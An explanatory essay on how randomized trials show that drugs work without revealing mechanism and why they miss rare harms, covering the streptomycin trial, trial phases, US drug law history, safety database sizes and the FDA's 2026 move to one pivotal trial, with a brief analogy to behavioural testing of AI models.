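# Randomized trials as assurance without mechanism, and why they miss rare harms

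## What it means to test a treatment by its results

Before a company may sell a new medicine, a regulator must agree that it works and is safe enough. In the United States that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA); in the European Union the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives an opinion and the European Commission decides. Both agencies rely above all on outcome evidence, which means counts of what happened to people who took the medicine, such as how many recovered, died or developed a rash. The main source of this evidence is the randomized controlled trial, a study that assigns people by chance to the treatment or to a comparison such as a dummy pill. Because chance determines who is in each group, a later difference between the groups comes from either the treatment or luck.

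None of this requires knowing the medicine's mechanism, the causal steps by which it produces its effects. The chemist Derek Lowe, writing in *Chemistry World*, gives the example of metformin, a widely used drug for type 2 diabetes whose mechanism remained unknown throughout its trials, its approval and its whole patented life. Similarly, when ezetimibe, which lowers cholesterol, was approved, its maker, Schering-Plough, could say only that it seemed to act on some transport protein in the gut wall. Regulators approved both drugs because trials showed that metformin lowered blood sugar and ezetimibe lowered cholesterol, and because their safety records looked acceptable.

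The US Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires a drug's label to summarize its mechanism of action or state that the mechanism is unknown. In *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, Lau and Seifert (2025) classified the mechanisms of new drugs approved over eleven years, and listed 49 of the FDA's 583 approvals (8%) as "unclear", against 12 of the EMA's 424 (3%). They interpret the gap as a greater American tolerance of uncertainty. That may be right, but only the FDA approved 32 of the 49, and companies may never have applied in Europe for some of those. *Network Analysis of Drug–target Interactions*, an older study, counts 61 drugs with no known target (the molecule a drug acts on) among 361 that the FDA approved between 2000 and 2015. Even a known target can explain only part of what a drug does. Lowe notes that statins, for example, seem to do more than their main target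 would account for.

So a regulator can have good grounds to approve a drug when nobody knows how it works, but the trials that provide those grounds can miss a deadly harm. Suppose a drug kills one in every 10,000 people who take it, and 3,000 people took it in the trials. The chance that it killed none of them is about 74% (0.9999^3000). Even honest, well-run trials that correctly found a benefit could therefore miss the deaths. If a million people then took the drug, it would kill about a hundred of them.

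Developers and outside testers also judge AI models largely by their behaviour, with limited knowledge of the internal computation behind it. A model that behaves well in every test may still do something dangerous once in a million uses. As in a randomized trial, whether testing could have caught the problem depends partly on how many cases were tested.

### Three claims that one trial may support

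"The trials went well" can mean that the treatment works on average, that doctors know its common harms, or that its rare harms stay below some rate. These claims need very different amounts of evidence, and trials that settle one may provide little evidence about another.

Trials exist mainly to test whether a treatment works on average. A treatment can improve the average result for a group and still harm some of its members. Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li (2021), in *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1*, describe an operation that kills some patients during surgery but lengthens survival overall. A comparison of average survival shows the overall gain but not these deaths.

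A trial can reveal common harms with little extra effort, provided that somebody records them. If a drug makes one person in 50 vomit, about 60 of every 3,000 people who take it will vomit, which is enough to notice the harm and estimate roughly how often it happens.

The claim about rare harms is weaker than it sounds, because it can only set an upper limit on how often they occur. If none of 3,000 people died of the drug, the data support a death rate below about 1 in 1,000 (by the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of people), but not a rate of zero. The imaginary drug that kills 1 in 10,000 is well below that limit, so the regulator's statement about it would be correct but would do little to protect the hundred people who die.

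Doctors usually rank trials above other kinds of evidence. According to *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2010), systematic reviews of good randomized trials generally count as the best evidence, and many advocates of evidence-based medicine use reasoning from mechanism for tasks such as generating hypotheses or ruling out implausible ones. This ranking makes most sense for the claim that a treatment works. Randomization removes bias from a comparison, but it cannot reveal a harm that nobody in the trial experienced.

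### The statistical terms, with one small example

A *sample* is the group that researchers study, as opposed to everyone the result is meant to cover. If 100 people with migraine try a new pill, they are a sample of the millions who might one day take it.

A *rate* is the share of people in a group to whom something happens. If 2 of the 100 people in a sample develop a rash, the rate in the sample is 2%.

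The rate among future patients could well be higher than 2%, since a different hundred people might have had four rashes, or none. The *upper confidence limit* is the highest rate that is still plausible given the sample. For 2 rashes in 100 people, the 95% upper limit is about 6%. If the true rate were just over 6%, only one trial in twenty of this size would produce two rashes or fewer, and a higher true rate would make that result even rarer. A larger sample with the same rate lowers the limit. For 20 rashes in 1,000 people, which is also 2%, the limit is about 2.9%.

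The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many trials. Upper limits calculated this way will be too low in at most about one trial in twenty. To say that this particular pill has a 95% chance of a rash rate below 6%, we would also need to judge how likely the various rates were before the trial began.

All these calculations assume *independent subjects*, which means that knowing one person's outcome doesn't help predict another's. If the 100 migraine patients were 50 pairs of identical twins, and the rash depended on a gene so that either both twins got it or neither did, the trial would contain only 50 independent observations. The two rashes would count as one affected pair in 50, and the upper limit would rise from 6% to about 9%.

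*Power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose a disease kills 20% of patients within six months, and a treatment lowers this to 15%. With 100 patients in each arm (group) of a trial, a standard test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. With 1,000 in each arm, power rises to about 84%. A small trial that finds no difference in benefits or harms is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

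### Events, harms and two ways to state a risk

People in trials fall ill for many reasons. The US rule on reporting from trials of investigational drugs, *IND safety reporting* in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal code), therefore defines an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". A suspected adverse reaction is an event that some evidence suggests the drug caused. An adverse reaction is an event that the drug did cause, which is what *harm* means from here on.

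How does anyone get from an event to a harm without knowing the mechanism? Mostly by way of the background rate, which is how often the same bad outcome occurs without the treatment. The rule has three cases:

- A single case can be enough if the event is uncommon and doctors know it to be strongly associated with drugs. The examples include liver injury and Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction.
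- One or more cases can be enough if the event has no such association but is otherwise uncommon in the people who take the drug. The example is a ruptured tendon.
- For events that the patients' disease produces anyway, or that are common in such patients for other reasons, the company has to compare groups and see whether the events occur more often with the drug.

In the last of these cases, the harm shows up only as a difference between totals. Suppose 12 in 1,000 patients on a drug have a heart attack within a year, against 10 in 1,000 on the dummy pill. If that difference is not luck, the drug caused about 2 extra heart attacks per 1,000. Nobody can say which 2 of the 12 they were, because all 12 medical records may look like those of ordinary heart attacks.

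The same numbers can also sound alarming or trivial depending on how one states them. *Absolute risk* is the rate of a harm, and a drug's extra absolute risk is the rate with the drug minus the background rate. *Relative risk* is the rate with the drug divided by the background rate. If a drug raises a harm from 1 to 2 per 10,000 people, the relative risk is 2, and a journalist can truthfully write that the drug doubles the risk, although it adds one case per 10,000. An increase from 1,000 to 2,000 per 10,000 has the same relative risk but adds 1,000 cases per 10,000.

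A patient deciding whether to take the drug mostly needs the absolute figure, as does anyone judging what a trial could have detected. If the risk doubles from 1 to 2 per 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people in each arm would have an average of 0.1 cases in one arm and 0.2 in the other. Most such trials would record no cases, though a trial of the same size had an 84% chance of detecting the fall in deaths from 20% to 15%.

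### Why benefit and rare harm differ in kind

A trial can measure a treatment's benefit well and still miss a serious harm, because the harm may be far rarer. A treatment that lowers deaths from 20% to 15% saves 500 people in every 10,000, while the imaginary fatal reaction kills one. For a disease that dangerous, a regulator who knew about the reaction would probably approve the drug anyway, with a warning. The same reaction could well lead the regulator to reject a hay fever tablet or a vaccine for healthy infants.

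Benefits are also easier to plan for than harms. Researchers name the benefit before the trial starts, choose how to measure it, and recruit enough patients to detect it. Qureshi and colleagues point out that researchers can't do the same for harms, because it is hard to anticipate every harm that may occur. Trialists rarely make a harm the main outcome, and the trials that support approval are often too short and too small to detect any but the most common harms. A later study can be large enough, but its researchers still have to look for the right harm.

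The way trials collect data on harms adds to the problem. Researchers may check every participant for a given symptom at planned times, or they may wait for participants to mention it. If they wait, an unexpected harm has to be bad or odd enough for a patient to bring it up. Someone then has to classify the report. If one patient's drowsiness and another's lethargy go under separate headings, the count for each can be too low to attract attention. Standard dictionaries such as MedDRA, which regulators use to code medical events, exist partly to prevent this. Broader groupings, such as all events that affect the heart, raise statistical power further, but they mix the harm in question with unrelated events.

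A long list of possible harms also creates false alarms. If a trial compares two groups on 200 kinds of event, with a test that errs 5% of the time, a harmless drug could produce up to about ten apparent differences by luck. Testing for a benefit named in advance involves one main comparison, so a chance difference is much less likely. An unexpected difference in some harm is therefore easy to dismiss, sometimes correctly, and easy to leave out of the published report. Qureshi and colleagues quote an anonymous trialist whose data showed more harm in the treated group as saying "we ditched it because we weren't expecting it". The trialist also worried about how the figures would affect people's understanding of the findings. One interview cannot show how common such omissions are, but it does mean that even the claim about common harms depends on what researchers chose to publish.

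Observational studies can follow many more people for longer than trials can, which makes them better suited to detecting rare and late harms, but without randomization they can mislead badly. Qureshi and colleagues give the example of hormone replacement therapy after menopause. Observational studies had suggested that it did not harm the heart, but large randomized trials then found more cardiovascular events among women who took it.

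US labelling law sets a much lower standard of proof for harm than for benefit. Under eCFR's *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling*, which covers older prescription drugs, a company may generally list a use for a drug only if adequate and well-controlled studies give substantial evidence that the drug works for it. But the company must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug is associated with a serious hazard, even if nobody has proved that the drug is the cause. This lower standard helps once somebody has noticed a case.

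## Showing that a treatment works without knowing how

A patient who takes a drug and recovers might have recovered anyway, so researchers need to know how similar patients fare without it. For some diseases they already know. Tuberculous meningitis had killed almost everyone who caught it, so when patients began to survive on the antibiotic streptomycin in the 1940s, doctors could credit the drug without a comparison group. The drug's effect on tuberculosis of the lungs was harder to judge. Crofton, who was a doctor on the main British trial, recalls in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004) that these patients often recovered without the drug, even when the disease was very advanced.

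Streptomycin worked against tuberculosis bacteria in test tubes and in guinea pigs. That was a good reason to try it on patients, but other drugs have done what theory predicted and still killed people. Doctors had also been wrong about tuberculosis before. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) describes sanocrysin, a gold compound that many doctors used from the mid-1920s to the mid-1930s. When researchers in Detroit tested it in 1931, they sorted 24 patients into two closely matched groups, and the group given distilled water did better than the group given sanocrysin.

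However, researchers can match patients only on factors they know matter. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1937) pointed out that no statistician can be aware of every factor that may be relevant to a medical problem. Random assignment avoids this problem because it doesn't require researchers to know which factors matter.

### Why random assignment works

Suppose a coin decides who gets the drug. Patients differ in age, in their genes, in how ill they are and in ways that nobody has discovered, but the coin lands the same way regardless. So none of these differences makes a patient more likely to end up in one arm. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, express the result of a trial as a sum:

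difference between the arms = average effect of the drug + imbalance in all other causes

If researchers could repeat the random assignment endlessly with the same patients, the imbalance in other causes of the outcome would average zero. The difference between the arms is therefore right on average, even if nobody can list those causes and even if the drug affects each patient differently.

In any single trial, though, the imbalance is rarely zero, so researchers need to know how large a difference luck alone could produce. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who worked on crop experiments in the 1920s, showed that they can calculate this from the random assignment itself.

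Suppose a trial gives a drug to three of six patients, chosen by lot. All three live, and the three without it die. If the drug does nothing for anyone, the same three patients would have died whichever arm they were in, so we can work out what result every other assignment would have produced. There are 20 ways to choose three patients out of six, and only one gives the drug to exactly the three who were going to live. A useless drug would therefore have had a 1 in 20 chance of looking this good. This probability is the *p-value*, and the method is Fisher's randomization test.

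The calculation uses no facts about the drug or the disease. It requires only that the 20 assignments be equally likely, which the researchers ensured by drawing lots. How they draw lots also matters. The Detroit team flipped a single coin to decide which group got sanocrysin, so only two assignments were possible. Even if everyone in one group had lived and everyone in the other had died, there would have been an even chance that the coin gave a useless drug to the group that lived. A separate flip for each of 12 matched pairs would have allowed 4,096 assignments.

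### The test on the streptomycin trial

In 1947, Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC) began admitting patients aged 15 to 30 with acute, worsening tuberculosis in both lungs to its streptomycin trial. It randomly assigned 55 patients to streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 to bed rest alone, the standard treatment. According to the MRC's 1948 report, 4 of the 55 patients given streptomycin (7%) and 14 of the 52 given bed rest alone (27%) died within six months. Crofton gives 15 deaths in the control arm, but *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial* (Armitage, 2009) puts the ratio of the two death rates at 3.70, which fits 14.

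To apply Fisher's test, assume again that the drug did nothing. The same 18 patients would then have died in any case, and chance would typically have put about 9 of them in the streptomycin arm. The probability that it put exactly *k* of them there is

P(*k*) = C(55, *k*) × C(52, 18 − *k*) / C(107, 18)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Adding up the probabilities for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 deaths gives 0.0064, or about 1 in 157. If we also count results at least as lopsided in the other direction, as researchers usually do, the p-value is about 0.009. (A stricter version would reshuffle patients only within each hospital and sex, because Hill, who designed the assignment, drew up a separate random series for each.)

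Armitage thinks Hill would have used a quicker approximation, the chi-square test, which puts the p-value between 0.01 and 0.001. The test in effect divides the difference in death rates between the arms by its *standard error*, a measure of how much such a difference typically varies by chance. Here the difference was about 20 percentage points and the standard error about 7, so the ratio was 2.72.

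The trial gave strong evidence that streptomycin saved lives over six months, but it was much less clear how many. A 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the death rate runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points.

### Keeping the comparison fair

Fisher's calculation allows for chance, but not for people who tamper with the assignment or treat the two arms differently afterwards. Several features of trial design are meant to prevent both problems.

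Before the 1940s, researchers who wanted a fair comparison usually gave the treatment to every second patient, so doctors knew which group the next patient would join. Matthews (2026) describes an MRC trial of a pneumonia serum in which there was evidence that doctors had deliberately put older patients in the control group to avoid wasting serum on them. Older patients were more likely to die, so this would have made the serum look better than it was. Hill reviewed the draft report in 1933, and his criticism was so damning that the MRC's secretary would not show it even to the researchers who had run the trial.

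The streptomycin trial prevented this by concealing the assignment. Hill's random series was kept in sealed, numbered envelopes at a central office, and staff opened the next envelope only after a panel had accepted a patient. This also protected the trial from outside pressure, since the drug was scarce enough to have a black market. Yoshioka reports that when a senior physician caught tuberculosis, the MRC found him a supply elsewhere to avoid making an exception to the admission rules.

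Matthews argues that Hill wanted random assignment mainly to stop doctors from tampering, and that Fisher's theory had little to do with it. Hill's 1937 textbook described alternation as a form of random allocation. Even without tampering, though, a trial that alternates patients lacks the basis for Fisher's calculation unless the patients arrive in random order. Matthews calls the assumption that they do the "Quasirandomness Fallacy".

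*Blinding* means keeping people from knowing who is in which arm. Patients who know they are getting a new drug may report feeling better, and doctors who know may look after them differently or read an ambiguous X-ray more hopefully. A dummy pill or injection can keep both patients and doctors from knowing. The streptomycin trial had no dummy treatment, and the two arms were usually in separate wards, so the staff knew who was getting the drug. But the three specialists who graded the X-rays did not, and neither did the bacteriologists. The lack of full blinding matters less for deaths, which are hard to misjudge, though differences in care could still have affected them.

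Patients also stop taking their drugs, and those who stop usually differ from those who continue. Suppose 100 patients are given a useless drug, and 20 of them are gravely ill. Ten of those 20 die, as do 4 of the other 80. The control arm has the same mix of patients and the same 14 deaths. If the gravely ill patients in the drug arm are too sick to swallow the pills, and the researchers drop them from the analysis, the death rate is 4 in 80 (5%) in the drug arm and 14% in the control arm. The useless drug then seems to prevent almost two thirds of deaths. To avoid this error, researchers use *intention-to-treat* analysis, in which they count all patients in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever they took.

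Under this rule, if a third of the patients in the drug arm stop taking the drug, their results dilute its measured effects. This usually makes estimates of benefit conservative, but it also dilutes harms, so a dangerous drug can look safer than it is.

Finally, researchers should fix the *endpoint*, the outcome they will count, before they see any results. The MRC's researchers tracked X-rays, fever, weight and bacteria in the sputum as well as deaths. According to Crofton, bacteria still grew from the sputum of 47 of the 55 streptomycin patients at six months, compared with 50 of the 52 controls. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.09 for that difference, so anyone who judged the drug by sputum alone might have called the trial inconclusive. A researcher who chooses the endpoint afterwards can pick whichever looks best. With ten independent endpoints and a 5% error rate for each, a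 useless drug has a 40% chance of appearing to improve or worsen at least one.

### How many patients a trial of benefit needs

If a share *p₁* of patients die without the drug and a share *p₂* die with it, the number of patients needed in each arm is roughly

n = 7.85 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two arms, and the denominator is the square of the difference the trial has to detect. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive and 0.84 to 80% power.

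Suppose a disease kills 30% of patients within six months and researchers hope a new drug will halve this to 15%. The formula gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1275) / 0.0225, or about 118 patients per arm and 236 in total. The trial can be this small because deaths are common and the drug would prevent half of them. If the drug lowered deaths only from 30% to 27%, the trial would need about 3,550 patients per arm. For the death rates in the streptomycin trial, the formula gives 54 per arm, close to what the MRC had, although nobody knew those rates beforehand.

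If none of the 118 people on the drug in the 236-patient trial had a particular reaction, it could still affect up to about 1 in 40 patients, according to the rule of three.

### Does one randomization balance the arms?

Deaton, an economist, and Cartwright, a philosopher, think many people expect too much of randomization. It balances the other factors that might explain a difference only on average over many imaginary repetitions, so any one trial may be badly unbalanced. The human genome has three billion base pairs, and if a variant at just one of them has a large effect and happens to be more common in one arm, the result can be far from the truth. Yet a manual they quote, from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank on evaluating aid programmes, states that a randomized comparison eliminates all such factors.

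This is correct, but the standard error and the p-value already allow for it. Imagine a trial of a useless drug with 100 patients in each arm. Of the 200 patients, 20 carry a gene that is sure to kill them, and nobody else will die. By chance, 14 carriers land in the control arm and 6 in the drug arm. The death rates are 14% and 6%, so the drug seems to save more than half of those who would have died. A split at least this uneven happens about one time in ten, and Fisher's test on the deaths gives that same probability as its p-value, about 0.10. The researchers would correctly conclude that luck could explain the difference, even though they don't know about the gene.

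Deaton and Cartwright accept this reply and credit Fisher with the insight behind it. Their remaining complaint is mostly about precision. If researchers already know that age or sex affects survival, they can get a more precise answer by deliberately balancing the arms on that factor, as Hill did when he drew up separate series for men and women. They also warn that the usual standard errors can mislead when a treatment has very uneven effects. If a drug does nothing for most patients but spares a few months in hospital, the estimate depends heavily on which arm those few patients are assigned to.

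Randomization can also lead to avoidable deaths when there is already good evidence that a treatment works. Deaton and Cartwright give the example of ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. Its inventors had seen the death rate fall from 80% to 20%. In their first randomized trial, the one baby on conventional care died and all 11 on ECMO lived. In a second randomized trial, four of the ten babies on conventional care died and none of the nine on ECMO did. It is hard to believe the second trial was necessary after so much evidence. But few new drugs come with evidence this strong, and regulators have to judge claims from companies that stand to profit from approval. Deaton and Cartwright themselves say that randomization is appropriate when there is good reason to doubt the experimenters' good faith.

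### What an average leaves open

Deaton and Cartwright also object that a trial gives only an average effect, and the standard error does not answer this objection. Out of every 100 patients like those in the streptomycin trial, about 27 died without the drug and 7 with it. Streptomycin could have produced this difference by saving 20 people and killing nobody, or by saving 27 and killing 7 who would have lived without it. A comparison of death rates cannot distinguish these cases, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The case records make the second possibility unlikely. Crofton reports that many patients suffered toxic effects, above all damage to the inner ear that made them giddy, but that none were severe enough for doctors to stop the treatment.

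The average also does not show which patients gain most. The statistician Senn (2004) describes *additivity* as "the notion or the hope" that a treatment's effect is nearly constant on some scale. If streptomycin cut every patient's risk of death to 27% of what it had been, a patient with a 60% risk would gain about 44 percentage points and one with a 4% risk only about 3. The same proportional cut for everyone may be a reasonable guess, but the two overall death rates cannot confirm it, and they are even weaker evidence about kinds of patient whom the MRC did not admit.

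The death rates also did not show why many patients on streptomycin improved and then got worse again. Bacteriologists found that the bacteria were becoming resistant, especially after the fourth month. The MRC had planned to give the drug daily for six months but cut this to four. It took further trials to show that streptomycin and another drug, para-aminosalicylic acid, worked far better together than either did alone. Crofton's team in Edinburgh later combined trial results with laboratory studies of resistance in individual patients, and reported curing every case of tuberculosis of the lungs. For several years other doctors did not believe the figures.

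## Testing in phases and deciding on approval

A trial large enough to show a benefit may give a new drug to hundreds of people before anyone knows whether it will hurt them. Companies therefore start with a few dozen people and move on to larger groups only if the results so far justify it. US regulations divide this testing into three phases.

### What each phase asks

Researchers use phase I trials to find out what dose people can tolerate and how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. These trials usually involve 20 to 80 people. Most are healthy volunteers, although researchers test very toxic drugs, such as many cancer treatments, on patients. To choose the first dose, researchers commonly take the highest dose that did animals no harm, convert it to a human equivalent and divide by at least 10. If the highest harmless dose in rats was 50 mg per kilogram of body weight, the standard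 conversion divides this by 6.2 to give about 8 mg, so the first volunteers would get at most 0.8 mg per kilogram.

Researchers then raise the dose in steps, giving each dose to a small group and using stopping rules they set in advance. Many cancer trials use the "3+3" rule. Three patients take a dose, and if none has an unacceptable reaction, the next three take a higher one. If one of the three has such a reaction, three more patients take the same dose, and the researchers go higher only if none of the additional patients does. They stop raising the dose if two patients have unacceptable reactions at the same dose.

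This rule works well for common reactions. If a dose causes an unacceptable reaction in half of patients, the chance that the researchers raise the dose is only 17%. The chance is 49% if 30% of patients have such a reaction and 91% if 10% do. If only one in 1,000 does, they will almost always raise the dose.

Even a cautious first dose can be far too high. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an experimental antibody, at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. The staff dosed them about ten minutes apart, and within a day all six were critically ill. They all survived. If the staff had waited a day after dosing the first volunteer, the drug would have injured only him. European regulators later advised researchers to leave a gap between dosing one volunteer and the next when first testing a new drug in people.

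Phase II trials test whether the drug seems to work in people with the disease, and at what dose. They usually involve no more than several hundred patients, and many of their stopping rules are meant to spare patients a useless drug. Suppose a cancer drug is worth pursuing only if it shrinks tumours in at least 20% of patients. Researchers can give it to 14 patients and stop if no tumour shrinks, because a drug that good would fail in all 14 only about 4% of the time (0.8^14).

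Phase III trials test whether the drug works well enough to justify approval. They usually enroll several hundred to several thousand patients and assign them to treatments at random. The regulator decides whether the drug is effective mainly from the results of one or more of these trials, called the *pivotal trials*.

An independent committee often checks the results while a phase III trial is still running, and can recommend ending it if one arm is doing much better. But repeated checks make it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. A useless drug has a 5% chance of looking different from the control in a single test at the end, and about a 14% chance of looking different in at least one of five evenly spaced tests. Committees therefore ask for much stronger evidence to stop early, often a p-value below 0.001. When a trial stops early for benefit, fewer people also take the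 drug, and for less time, before it goes on sale.

Testing in stages limits how many people a very dangerous drug can harm. If a drug kills one in 20 people and a company gives it straight to 3,000, about 150 will die. A phase I trial of 40 people would have an 87% chance of at least one death, and the researchers would stop the trial at the first death. Later phases can reveal rarer harms, as the table shows for typical numbers of people taking the drug.

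| People taking the drug | Chance of at least one case if the harm affects 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I: 40 | 99% | 33% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Phase II: 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| Phase III: 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

### How the law came to require this

In 1937 American doctors were already using sulfanilamide, an effective treatment for some bacterial infections, in tablets and powders. The S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid version, so it dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the flavour, appearance and smell of its "elixir" but did not test its safety, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA's legal ground for seizing the product was that the name "elixir" implied it contained alcohol, which it did not.

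Congress then passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the agency didn't object, normally within 60 days, the company could sell the drug. The company did not have to show that the drug worked.

A very small test would have been enough to show that the elixir was deadly. About 30% of the people known to have taken it died. If it had been equally deadly to laboratory animals, a test on ten of them would have had a 97% chance of killing at least one.

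Thalidomide was much harder to catch. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It caused severe birth defects, especially missing or shortened limbs, in an estimated 10,000 children. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to clear the drug because she found the safety data inadequate. Her early concern was nerve damage in adults. She had still not cleared it when Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to the birth defects. By then the American company seeking approval had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors as part of what it called an investigation, and some American children had the same defects.

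Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. Companies now had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and could no longer start selling it just because a deadline had passed. They also had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) reproduces the statutory definition, which calls for "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. The FDA set out the three phases of testing in its 1963 regulations.

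The harm thalidomide caused led to a rule about benefit because Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices and dubious advertising since 1959, already had a stalled bill, and the disaster gave it the public support it needed. The rule would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug worked as a sedative. Testing it on more patients would not necessarily have helped either. A trial could have given thalidomide to 10,000 people without causing a birth defect if none of them was in early pregnancy.

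### How many people take a drug before approval

A product's *safety database* consists of everyone who took it before approval and whose adverse events the researchers recorded. For drugs intended for long-term treatment of diseases that aren't life-threatening, the FDA and EMA both use E1, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. E1 recommends that at least 1,000 to 1,500 people take the drug, 300 of them for six months and 100 for a year.

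These are small numbers for a drug that millions of people may take for decades. If none of the 100 people who took it for a year had a particular harm, the harm could still affect up to about 3% of people within a year (by the rule of three). *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) notes that the guideline gives no reason for choosing 300 and 100.

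They also counted how many people had taken each of 200 new medicines that the EU approved from 2000 to 2010. The median was 1,708 people for the 161 standard medicines and 438 for the 39 "orphan" medicines, which treat rare diseases. Only 19 of the standard medicines had been taken by more than 5,000 people, and 20 had been taken by fewer than 500. The median for standard medicines was not much higher than the 1,480 that an earlier study had found for successful British applications in the late 1980s.

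Even these figures may overstate what regulators knew. Duijnhoven and colleagues counted anyone who had taken at least one dose, including healthy volunteers, so someone who took a single tablet counted as much as a patient treated for a year. They found that about 80% of the 84 medicines for long-term use met the E1 minimums, but they assumed that a medicine complied if its public report gave no long-term figure. For 49 of the 84, the reports showed that fewer than 1,000 people had taken the medicine for a year.

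Six of the 200 medicines later left the market or had their approval suspended. They had been tested in a median of 2,161 people, slightly more than the median for the medicines that stayed, but six medicines are too few to tell us much about whether larger trials prevent withdrawals.

Duijnhoven and colleagues propose raising the minimum number of people studied long-term to between 1,000 and 1,500. If 1,500 people took a drug for a year without a particular harm occurring, the upper limit on its yearly rate would fall from 3% to 0.2%. They do not propose much larger trials before approval, because of the cost and because patients and doctors want new medicines quickly.

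### Why regulators asked for two trials

For decades the FDA generally read the 1962 law as requiring at least two adequate and well-controlled trials. A trial usually succeeds if a useless drug would have had no more than a 1 in 40 chance (0.025) of doing so well against the control. This *one-sided* test counts only luck in the drug's favour, and corresponds to a two-sided test at 5%, which counts luck in both directions. If a company runs two independent trials of a useless drug, the chance that both succeed is

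0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600

This assumes that the company runs only two trials. If it ran five and could pick any two successes, a useless drug would have about a 1 in 170 chance of passing. So it matters that the FDA sees the failures too, and its guidance says that all relevant trials count in its evaluation.

The share of successes that are false also depends on how many of the drugs in trials work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of which work, in trials with 80% power. After one trial each, 80 of the working drugs and about 22 of the 900 useless ones have succeeded, so more than a fifth of the successes are false. If approval requires two successes, 64 working drugs are approved, along with about half a useless one on average. The second trial removes nearly all the false successes but also rejects another 16 drugs that work. If half of the 1,000 drugs worked, only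 about 3% of the successes after one trial would be false, and there would be less reason to require a second.

A single trial can also protect against luck. A company could combine the patients from two trials into one, and the regulator could require a result that a useless drug would produce only once in 1,600 trials. A drug that works would then succeed about 77% of the time, compared with 64% for two separate trials.

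The better argument for a second trial is that the first may be biased. For example, a distinctive side effect can break the blinding by revealing to patients that they are taking the drug, so that they report feeling better even though it is useless. A larger trial would measure this false benefit more precisely, and an identical second trial would probably repeat the error. The FDA therefore notes in its guidance that two trials of different design can be more persuasive than two of the same design. A company might test a diabetes drug first in patients who are treating the disease only with diet and exercise, and then in patients who already take other diabetes drugs.

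### The FDA's move towards one trial

In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that the FDA would normally require one pivotal trial plus confirmatory evidence. Marty Makary was then the agency's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. Congress had explicitly allowed approval on this basis since 1997, so changing the default needed no new law.

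Supporters of requiring only one trial accept that two trials reduce false positives in theory. But they argue that even four trials can reach the wrong conclusion if the control treatment is substandard or the researchers choose their statistical methods afterwards, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*. They also expect companies to save money, since a pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. They are right about bad trials, but that does not show that one good trial is as reliable as two good trials of different design.

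In the same article, Deva Puranam, a former quality official at the drug company Viatris, objects that regulators could mistake outlier results for breakthroughs. The example of the 1,000 drugs shows that this worry is reasonable for drugs that were unlikely to work in the first place. Puranam would accept a single trial if it were larger, more diverse and more rigorous, and also suggests mandatory studies after approval.

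Other critics were more concerned with how the FDA made the change. *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials objected to how the agency developed and announced it. In BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, the consultant Steven Grossman says companies used to have to argue that one trial was enough, whereas now the FDA would have to tell them they need a second. Still, he doubts that the number of one-trial approvals will rise much.

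One reason is that the FDA already approved many drugs this way. BioSpace cites an estimate by the research firm AgencyIQ that 66% of the new molecular entities approved by the agency's drug centre in 2024 relied on one trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies per approval was one. Most approvals did not necessarily have only one study, and the average must have been far higher, because Kaplan's database contains 6,763 studies and the FDA approves roughly 50 novel drugs a year. The database also covers every study linked to an approved drug, not only pivotal trials.

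In June 2026 the FDA published its draft guidance, which is more cautious than the article. It describes two ways to win approval with one trial:

- The company can combine an adequate and well-controlled trial with strong confirmatory evidence. The FDA generally expects this to come from other trials, for example of the same drug in a closely related disease or of approved drugs in the same class.
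- If the company has no such evidence, it can run a "highly persuasive" trial and support it with results from earlier phases. The trial should normally count an outcome that matters to patients, such as death or irreversible illness, and show broadly consistent results across important groups of patients.

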